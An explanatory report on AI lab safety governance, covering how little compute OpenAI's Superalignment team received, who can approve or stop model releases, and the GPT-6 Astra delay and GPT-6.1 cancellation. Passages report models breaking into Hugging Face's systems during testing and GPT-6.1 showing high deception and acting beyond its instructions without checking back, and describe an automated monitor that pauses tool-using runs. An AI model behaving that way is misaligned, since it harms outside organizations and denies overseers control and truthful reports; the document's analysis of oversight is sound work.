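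OpenAI's Superalignment team never received the 20% of computing power that the company had promised. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that its compute came out of the company's regular quarterly budget. OpenAI's researchers could request extra "flex" compute for new projects between budget meetings, but executives routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions.

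Superalignment therefore had a public promise of computing power but no budget of its own. A researcher planning a year-long experiment needed favorable decisions at several budget meetings in a row. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing power had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

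In April 2026, The New Yorker reported that the team got between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's compute, according to four people who had worked on the team or closely with it. Tech Brew wrote that this was on the oldest hardware, though a researcher on the team said only that "most" of it was on the oldest cluster. Team members believed OpenAI was saving its better chips for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point, saying the commitment had never been realistic.

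Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who sympathized with the team, most of whom spoke anonymously. Some of Kahn's sources feared losing their jobs or their shares in OpenAI. But the two accounts agree on the main point, and OpenAI could have rebutted them by publishing the team's allocation.

### How little 20% could mean

One of Kahn's sources said the company never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. The promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. The phrase "secured to date" mattered even more, because it limited the promise to a share of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, and the company kept adding chips.

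The table shows what share of OpenAI's total compute each reading would imply if its fleet of chips tripled every year. The growth rate is an assumption, not an OpenAI figure.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of whatever the company has each year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% of the 2023 fleet every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 5% of the 2023 fleet every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
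| 2% of the 2023 fleet for three years, then 14% | 2% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Over the four years, the first reading would provide 40 times as much compute as either of the last two. OpenAI's wording doesn't support the first reading, though many people probably had it in mind when they heard "20%". It is also unclear whether "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. If it did, every row except the first would be too low.

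How far the reported 1% to 2% falls short of the promise depends on which reading is used. It is far below 20% of the 2023 fleet. But if the fleet had tripled by mid-2024, 2% of it would equal 6% of the 2023 fleet, which would satisfy the promise at 5% a year. The company could then truthfully say it was on schedule to deliver 20% while giving the team 2% of its current compute.

No one could prove in 2024 that OpenAI had broken its promise, because the promise covered four years, ending in July 2027. A useful promise would have specified an amount of compute for each quarter, the type of chip, and who could reduce the allocation.

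### OpenAI's reply to the Senate

In July 2024, members of the U.S. Senate asked OpenAI whether it would honor the promise and, if not, what percentage of its compute was going to AI safety. OpenAI replied that it had committed at least 20% of the compute it had secured to AI safety "over a multi-year period" and was still upholding this commitment. It wrote that the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". It did not say how much compute it had used for safety.

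The 2023 announcement partly supports OpenAI's position. It promised the compute to superintelligence alignment rather than to one team, and said "we expect many teams to contribute". But it also described the new team's work as additional to existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. By 2024 the company described the purpose as "AI safety", which could include that existing work. If OpenAI counted ordinary product testing, it could meet much of the commitment without reallocating any computing power.

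The reply is also hard to reconcile with what Murati reportedly told Leike. If the commitment was never realistic, OpenAI should not have told senators it was upholding that commitment. The two statements are consistent only if Murati was talking about 20% for Superalignment alone and the letter referred to 20% for all safety work.

OpenAI may have had good reasons to refuse some requests. Superalignment had about 25 people when it closed, roughly 3% of the 770 or so OpenAI had employed the previous November. Having 20% of the compute would have given it about six times the company's average per employee, and a small team might have struggled to use that much well. But with 1% to 2%, it had less than the average, even though it planned to use compute in place of people.

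### Did the team lose its compute when it lost Sutskever?

Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and sat on its board. In November 2023 he voted to dismiss Sam Altman and gave him the news. After Altman returned, Sutskever left the board and never came back to work, though he formally remained an employee until May 2024. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever had no role in directing the team after Thanksgiving, and that nobody else on it had enough influence to argue successfully for its compute.

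Five sources told Kahn that the compute problems got worse after the board crisis. This fits the view that an overseer's power depends on standing, since the promise stayed the same while the team's most senior advocate lost his influence. One source disagreed, saying the team had these problems from the start.

Both accounts could be true. If compute was already short when one of the team's leaders was on the board, high rank was not enough to secure it, though rank had still helped if the shortage then got worse. Neither account includes quarterly figures, which would show how much of the shortage came before November. OpenAI was also growing quickly, and customer demand could have reduced the team's share even if Sutskever had stayed.

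A fixed allocation that executives could not cut would have protected the team better than a respected leader did. But the same executives would have had to grant it, and might have refused if they knew it was binding.

### OpenAI's later reorganizations

OpenAI has reorganized its safety staff several times since. In October 2024 it closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for highly capable AI. Platformer reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had also disbanded a small team called Mission Alignment.

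A larger change followed in July 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the company's safety teams now answer to Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving after two years in the role. Stan counts the reorganization as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research lead.

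People who favor embedded safety teams may welcome the change, but an executive responsible for both research and safety may have to choose between them when chips run short. A safety experiment postponed until the next quarter is much easier to overlook than a missed research goal.

In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied disbanding it. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the two sides agree on more than the denial suggests. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and senior staff in existing teams now handle separate risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

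Even without layoffs, such a change can weaken a team's claim to compute. One team that assesses every catastrophic risk can make a single request and show what it will leave untested if executives refuse. Several smaller groups must each make their own request and may compete with each other. Jain could prevent this by holding one allocation for all of them, but OpenAI has not said that she does.

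That same August, OpenAI gave up a good deal of computing time for safety. It paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened and tested its research systems, and it put its largest planned training run on hold. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) traces these decisions partly to July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. It also traces them to August 7, when test results for an unreleased model called Astra were so strong that the company could not rule out a "critical" level of cyber risk.

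These decisions suggest that OpenAI sometimes puts safety ahead of speed, but they don't show that its safety staff had gained control of compute, since the company's leaders decided on the pause after a very public failure.

### Other companies

At other companies, public disputes have mostly been about staffing rather than computing power. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in early 2023. Platformer reported that the team had about 30 people in 2020 and seven after a reorganization in October 2022. The team had helped product designers apply rules written by a separate Office of Responsible AI, which Microsoft kept. The company said it was investing more in responsible AI overall.

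Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the staff into generative AI, according to The Information. The team already had little independence, since Business Insider had reported that it had to negotiate at length with other parts of the company before it could carry out its plans. Moving the staff closer to the products may have given them information earlier, while leaving product managers in charge of their time.

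A count of closed teams would miss the growth of safety work elsewhere in a company, as at Google. Wired reported in January 2024 that Google was splitting up a team that reviewed its AI projects for ethical problems. In August 2024, the Google DeepMind team working on the safety of highly capable AI wrote that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024.

After leaving OpenAI, Leike joined its competitor Anthropic in May 2024 to continue similar research. Anthropic has also lost safety staff. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter about how hard it was to let values govern actions. The letter did not describe a dispute over compute. When OpenAI paused some training that August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down.

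The smallest reported safety team was at xAI. The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that the team had two or three people for most of 2025. At the time, xAI was training its models on one of the world's largest chip clusters. A team that small could hardly examine every new model closely, however many chips it had.

The White House accord could lead to another round of reorganizations by the end of December. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, is among the companies that agreed to form internal safety teams. Any of these companies could form its team by relabeling existing staff.

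### Why the shares are hard to compare

Companies and their staff have released figures on the resources that go to safety, but no two figures in this table measure the same thing.

| Company | Figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 promise | 20% of compute secured by July 2023 | How the company would spread it over four years |
| OpenAI, Superalignment team | 1% to 2% of compute, according to four people | Compute used by other safety teams |
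| OpenAI, 2026 monitoring | About 20% more compute for the work it covers | How much work it covers |
| Microsoft, 2024 | More than 400 people working on responsible AI | What they do and how much compute they have |
| Google DeepMind, 2023 | 39% growth in one safety team | The team's size |
| xAI, 2025 | Two or three people | Safety work by other staff |

OpenAI's two 20% figures are especially easy to confuse. The promised 20% was for research, while the 2026 figure is the extra computing needed to monitor risky work as it runs. If OpenAI monitored 30% of its computing, its total compute use would rise by 6%, none of which safety researchers could use for their own experiments.

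Headcounts can also mislead. The 400 people who worked on responsible AI at Microsoft were about 0.2% of its workforce, but most of its employees don't build AI, and only a little over half of the 400 did this work full time. It would be better to compare them with the number of people developing Microsoft's AI products, but that would require deciding whether to count people like an engineer who spends one day a week on a chatbot.

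Staff numbers are also becoming a worse measure of what a team can do, because two safety teams of the same size could have very different amounts of computing power. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers now use AI agents throughout the day, and suggests that an automated AI researcher could also do safety research. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000. A team of 25 working 250 days a year would use about $3.8 million of computing at the first rate and about $44 million at the second.

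A safety team's share of computing power also depends on the age of its chips. Suppose half of a company's chips are old and the other half are new and three times as fast. A safety team with 2% of the chips, all old, has only 1% of the company's computing power.

The hardest problem is deciding what counts as safety work. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes harmful answers less likely, but it also makes the model a better product. A company that counts all such training as safety work can report using a large share of its computing power for safety without funding anyone to look for problems that would delay a launch. In 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Without an agreed definition, a company could meet that target mainly by relabeling work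 it already does.

Figures from the same company over time would be more useful than comparisons between companies, as long as the company kept the same definition. A single snapshot like Anthropic's can't show whether a safety team keeps its compute when a product deadline approaches. The regular, audited reports Lifland proposes could, particularly if companies also had to report how much compute their safety teams had requested.

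### Would more compute have changed a release?

More compute would probably have affected Superalignment's research long before it affected OpenAI's releases. The team worked on controlling future systems and had no power to approve current ones. Kahn's sources described research the team could not do, but they did not name a model that OpenAI would have delayed or changed because of that work.

After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended using resources differently, with more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was developing and less on theoretical ways to make later ones safe. Testing is more likely to affect the next launch because it can reveal a specific flaw in a product. The August 2026 pause is an example. OpenAI had defined a critical level of cyber risk in advance, tested Astra, and slowed down when it could not rule out that the model had reached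 that level.

Long-term research can still be a good use of compute, because researchers who wait until a model is dangerous before studying how to control it may not have enough time. In September 2026, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no AI company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. More research in 2023 and 2024 might have produced better monitoring by then, but nobody can tell whether Superalignment's blocked experiments would have worked.

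A large transfer of compute could also have slowed releases by taking chips away from the people building new models. If OpenAI gave a fifth of its compute to safety researchers, the remainder would have to grow by a quarter to replace what was lost. With a fleet that tripled every year, this would set the rest of the company back about two and a half months, assuming that progress depended only on compute. If the safety researchers' allocation stayed fixed at 20% of the 2023 fleet, the setback would shrink to about three weeks in the second year. Executives had a commercial reason to avoid even a short delay, whatever they thought of the research.

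The case is strong evidence that a public promise does not give a safety team control over compute. It is much weaker evidence about what such control would achieve, because Superalignment never had it. With much more compute, the team might have found a serious problem in a model OpenAI was about to launch, but Leike would still have had to persuade someone else to stop the launch.

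## Who can stop a release at an AI company

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, has the final say over a launch. A group of safety leaders advises on the most capable models, and the board can overrule the decision. OpenAI has publicly explained why it delayed or canceled several launches, so outsiders can compare the rules with what the company did. Other AI companies write their own rules, which may give overseers more or less power.

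### How OpenAI approves a model

The framework covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" level if it would significantly add to an existing threat, and the "Critical" level if it could create a new kind of threat. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models need them during development too.

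Approval has five steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on the model and put the results in a capabilities report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders, reads the report. It decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper tests, such as experts' attempts to misuse it.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a safeguards report on how it could cause severe harm, how well the protections work and how much risk remains.
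4. The group recommends a release, asks for more evidence, or recommends stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
5. The chief executive or a delegate decides.

| | Part in a release | Can it stop one? | Who appoints or dismisses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation | No | The chief executive or a delegate appoints members for one year |
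| Chief executive or delegate | Makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk | Yes | The board can dismiss the chief executive, who picks any delegate |
| Board and its Safety and Security Committee | Can demand reports and review decisions | Yes, because the board can reverse a decision | The framework has no rule on this |

OpenAI's framework prevents the group from blocking a launch by stalling. It specifies that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", and the chief executive can decide without the group. A member can ask for one more test before launch day, but OpenAI doesn't have to delay the launch to run it.

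The framework also does not specify who the delegate should be, so the chief executive could choose either the head of products or the head of safety. Choosing the head of safety would give an overseer the power to approve releases until the chief executive took it back.

### What the advisory group controls

The Safety Advisory Group has no budget of its own, since the chief executive or a delegate is responsible for resourcing the framework. Its standing is also weak, because a member who objects to a launch may later need the chief executive's approval to be reappointed. The chief executive also appoints the chair, who makes any final decisions for the group, so one appointee can decide what it recommends.

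The group has more control over information. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group decides. It can call for deeper tests when a model may be close to the Critical level, and it can ask outside experts for an independent opinion. OpenAI also promises to keep a record of the group's reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, except for highly sensitive details. A chief executive who overruled the group might therefore have to explain the decision to many worried staff.

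The group could have considerable real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's terms, without any formal authority over releases. A chief executive with dozens of other decisions to make may accept its recommendations without studying the evidence. An outsider cannot tell from the rules whether this happens, because they would be the same whether the chief executive always followed the group's advice or nobody read it.

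Competition can also weaken the group's case against a release. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another company releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other company's. Even with those conditions, a member who objects to a launch may have to answer the argument that a similarly dangerous model is already available.

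OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026, is the framework that California's SB 53 requires the company to publish and follow. It also serves the EU's code of practice. It commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. The company must also write down why it considers the risks acceptable, drawing on the advisory group's recommendations. The document refers readers to the 2025 rules for details of who approves a deployment.

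A chief executive who overruled the group and recorded a reason would therefore probably have complied. A promise to wait for the group's consent would be easier to enforce, but OpenAI hasn't made one. In the EU, the directors of its Irish subsidiary are responsible for overseeing systemic risk, but the document doesn't mention a separate right for them to refuse a launch.

### What the board can reverse

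In September 2024, OpenAI said that its board's Safety and Security Committee would help oversee launches, with "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed". The *Verge* article reproduced in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* named the members as Zico Kolter (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Altman, the chief executive, had been an original member but was no longer on the committee, which removed the conflict of interest in his helping to check his own decisions.

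It is less clear whether the committee can stop a launch on its own. OpenAI's 2024 statement gave it this authority "along with the full board", and under the 2025 framework the board may reverse a decision. A committee that wanted to stop a launch might therefore have to persuade the other directors first.

Directors also depend on executives for most of what they know about a model. The directors who tried to remove Altman in 2023 alleged that he had deceived them about safety protocols, according to Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker's April 2026 investigation. An independent investigation of the allegations behind the attempt produced no written report, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether they were true. If they were, the board had the highest formal authority in the company but lacked the facts it needed to use it.

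The power to reverse a decision is also less useful when a release is permanent. OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep. In July 2025 Altman announced a delay to an open-weight model due out the following week because the team needed more time for safety tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, as saying "this one can't be deprecated". The board has to act before such a model launches, so it has to hear about any serious doubts in time.

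OpenAI's charter once included a promise to stop competing with another developer that came closer to building highly capable AI safely, and to help it instead. Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI, had fought for this clause. According to his notes, as Tech Brew describes them, the 2019 investment deal with Microsoft gave Microsoft a veto over any merger with such a developer. Amodei now runs Anthropic, a competitor, so he is not a neutral source. But if his account is right, OpenAI gave an investor the kind of binding veto that it later withheld from its safety advisers, who had less bargaining power.

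### Staff warnings before the 2026 attacks

OpenAI's models attacked outside organizations in July 2026, while the company was testing them. Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives, worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The New York Times, whose reporters saw the messages, reports in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) that the executives ignored the warning and told the employees that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time.

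OpenAI replied that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems, according to a summary in The Straits Times, which republished the story. The company had already conceded in an August technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", as quoted in Sabin (2026), *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

The emails are good evidence that staff could raise a concern with the right people and still be overruled to keep a release on schedule. They are weaker evidence of what would have happened if the executives had listened, because better monitoring might still have missed the models' behavior.

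A veto over releases might not have helped either, because the damage came before any launch decision. OpenAI's framework can apply to powerful agents used only inside the company, and to models still in development if the company expects them to pose a severe risk. But its approval process is designed mainly for deployment. To prevent harm during a test, an overseer needs the power to stop the test or to block it until proper monitoring is in place.

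Direct access to the board does not always settle such disputes. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people who said that staff had taken security concerns to top leaders and directors, in some cases before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. Their concern was that outsiders would steal information on OpenAI's technology, which is a different problem from a model that misbehaves. The five people may also remember the meetings less favorably than the executives do, and two people told Reuters that OpenAI had begun to change its approach to security.

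### Why OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented case of OpenAI holding back a major product. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced on August 7, 2026 that the model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and said it would test Astra further and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. On September 1 it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level but that the safeguards were now good enough, and it released the model on September 3.

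OpenAI explained its decisions in two long posts, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). Both use "we" for every decision and mention neither the advisory group nor the board's committee. Under the company's rules, the group should have reviewed the evidence and the chief executive or a delegate should have decided. The group may well have urged a delay, but the posts would probably have read the same if the chief executive had wanted the delay, or if the executives had feared another public failure more than losing a few weeks.

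The July attacks had put OpenAI under heavy scrutiny, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the company was preparing for an expected sale of shares to the public. A second incident could have been very expensive. But the delay was a real sacrifice, whatever the motive. Anthropic was also preparing for a share sale and had said it did not need to slow down, so OpenAI risked losing customers to it with every week of delay. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

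The written threshold probably mattered more than any individual's formal power. Because OpenAI had defined the Critical level in advance, a test result could trigger obligations. Once the company decided on August 7 that Astra might be at that level, it required monitoring during training, tests and any use of the model with tools. An overseer who wanted this monitoring could cite an existing rule instead of having to persuade executives that the danger justified a new one.

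The threshold still left the hardest judgment to the company. In tests of whether the models could be tricked into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still complied with about one request in twelve, and someone had to decide whether the remaining layers of protection made up for that. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and no test result can establish what counts as sufficient. Whoever makes that judgment can approve or refuse nearly any model whose results are reasonably good.

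OpenAI also had not finished updating its rules for the Critical level when it said that Astra might have reached it. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18, eleven days after the company's statement about Astra, that the rewriting was still under way. The September 1 post clearing Astra relies on the framework and does not mention a finished revision. OpenAI had not promised to finish the update first, but the people judging Astra seem to have been improvising some of the standards while its release was pending.

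US officials also saw Astra before its release, under a voluntary scheme. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they had not asked for any changes. This is weak evidence that the model was safe, because officials who see a model only at its developer's invitation have little leverage if they object to what they find.

### Why OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what the company regarded as high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision on September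 28, after the Wall Street Journal broke the news that day.

OpenAI's cancellation is better evidence than the Astra delay that safety findings can change a release. The company gave up the launch entirely instead of postponing it by a few weeks, and it cited the model's own behavior rather than an accident that had already embarrassed it. The decision came before the press report, so the report cannot have caused it. But OpenAI was still under intense general pressure, since the July attacks were recent and it signed the White House accord the next day.

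Jain explained the decision, but that doesn't establish who made it. The safety staff may have recommended against the release, and the executives may have agreed. Or the executives may have already lost confidence in the model and asked the person with the most credibility on safety to explain why. The chief executive may also have delegated the decision to a safety leader, which the rules permit. An overseer's formal power would have stopped the release only in that last case, and OpenAI has not said that this happened.

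The framework may have had some influence. It treats deception as a reason to doubt a model's safeguards, though not as a separate danger like cyberattacks and weapons. One way to show that a highly capable model is safe is to show that it has little tendency to deceive or scheme. If GPT-6.1 could hack as well as GPT-6 and was more deceptive, OpenAI would have found this harder to show. An overseer without a veto could have used this point to oppose the launch.

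Cancelling GPT-6.1 was also probably easier for OpenAI to accept than losing GPT-6 would have been, because customers already had the new flagship and the company lost only an upgrade. OpenAI had delayed GPT-6 but still released it. The two models had different problems, so the comparison proves little, but the different outcomes are what one would expect if a company listens to its safety staff more readily when less money is at stake. GPT-6.1 is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if safety staff opposed the next flagship.

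### Releasing a model to fewer people

A company can also restrict who gets a model or what they can do with it. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra only to businesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). It let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. The advisory group can recommend conditions like these when it thinks the planned safeguards are too weak.

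An adviser may find it easier to get a release restricted than refused. With a restricted release, the product team still gets a launch, the company still earns some money, and the staff learn how the model behaves before millions of people have it. The insurer's head of AI risk could similarly propose that the claims agent start with claims written in fluent English and leave the rest to human adjusters. That would limit the harm she suspects while she collects better evidence, but it would also delay some customers' payments because of how they write. The product chief might agree to this much more readily than to a three-month delay.

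In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations so that they could secure their software, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, June 2026). On June 9, it launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. For about two months, the company gave up sales that it could have made by releasing Mythos widely.

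The restriction is evidence that Anthropic acted on a safety concern, but outsiders cannot tell from it whether an overseer insisted on it or the executives chose it themselves. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to be careful. A company whose product helped criminals break into hospitals could face lawsuits and new laws, and a program that helps large organizations fix their software can win customers. The decision is no less useful for safety, but Mythos is a poor test of whether overseers can stop a launch that the rest of the company wants.

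### Letting staff pause a model while it is running

In August 2026, OpenAI gave its staff a more definite power to stop work inside the company. An automated system now monitors training and testing in which OpenAI's more capable models use tools. If the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

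The 30-minute rule reverses the usual burden of proof. An overseer who opposes a launch normally has to convince an executive that the danger is real. Under the rule, she has to pause the work unless the team can rule out the danger. An engineer who thinks an alert has only a 10% chance of being serious might stay silent to protect her reputation if she were just an adviser. Because the rule requires her to pause, nobody has a good reason to blame her for a false alarm.

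OpenAI's rule on pausing has gaps. The company "expects" a pause but has not explained what happens if the research team wants to continue and the safety team doesn't. Staff who deal with false alarms every night may start to dismiss alarms too quickly. The monitoring system also has to detect a problem before anyone can act on it, and its operators need enough compute to keep it working as models become more capable.

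A similar rule for launches would disrupt OpenAI's business much more. Pausing an experiment may waste a few hours of computing, while holding back a flagship model until its developers can rule out serious harm might delay its release for months or prevent it altogether. OpenAI's leaders would have to commit to the rule before they knew which product it would affect. They have made such a commitment for experiments but kept the right to decide on releases case by case.
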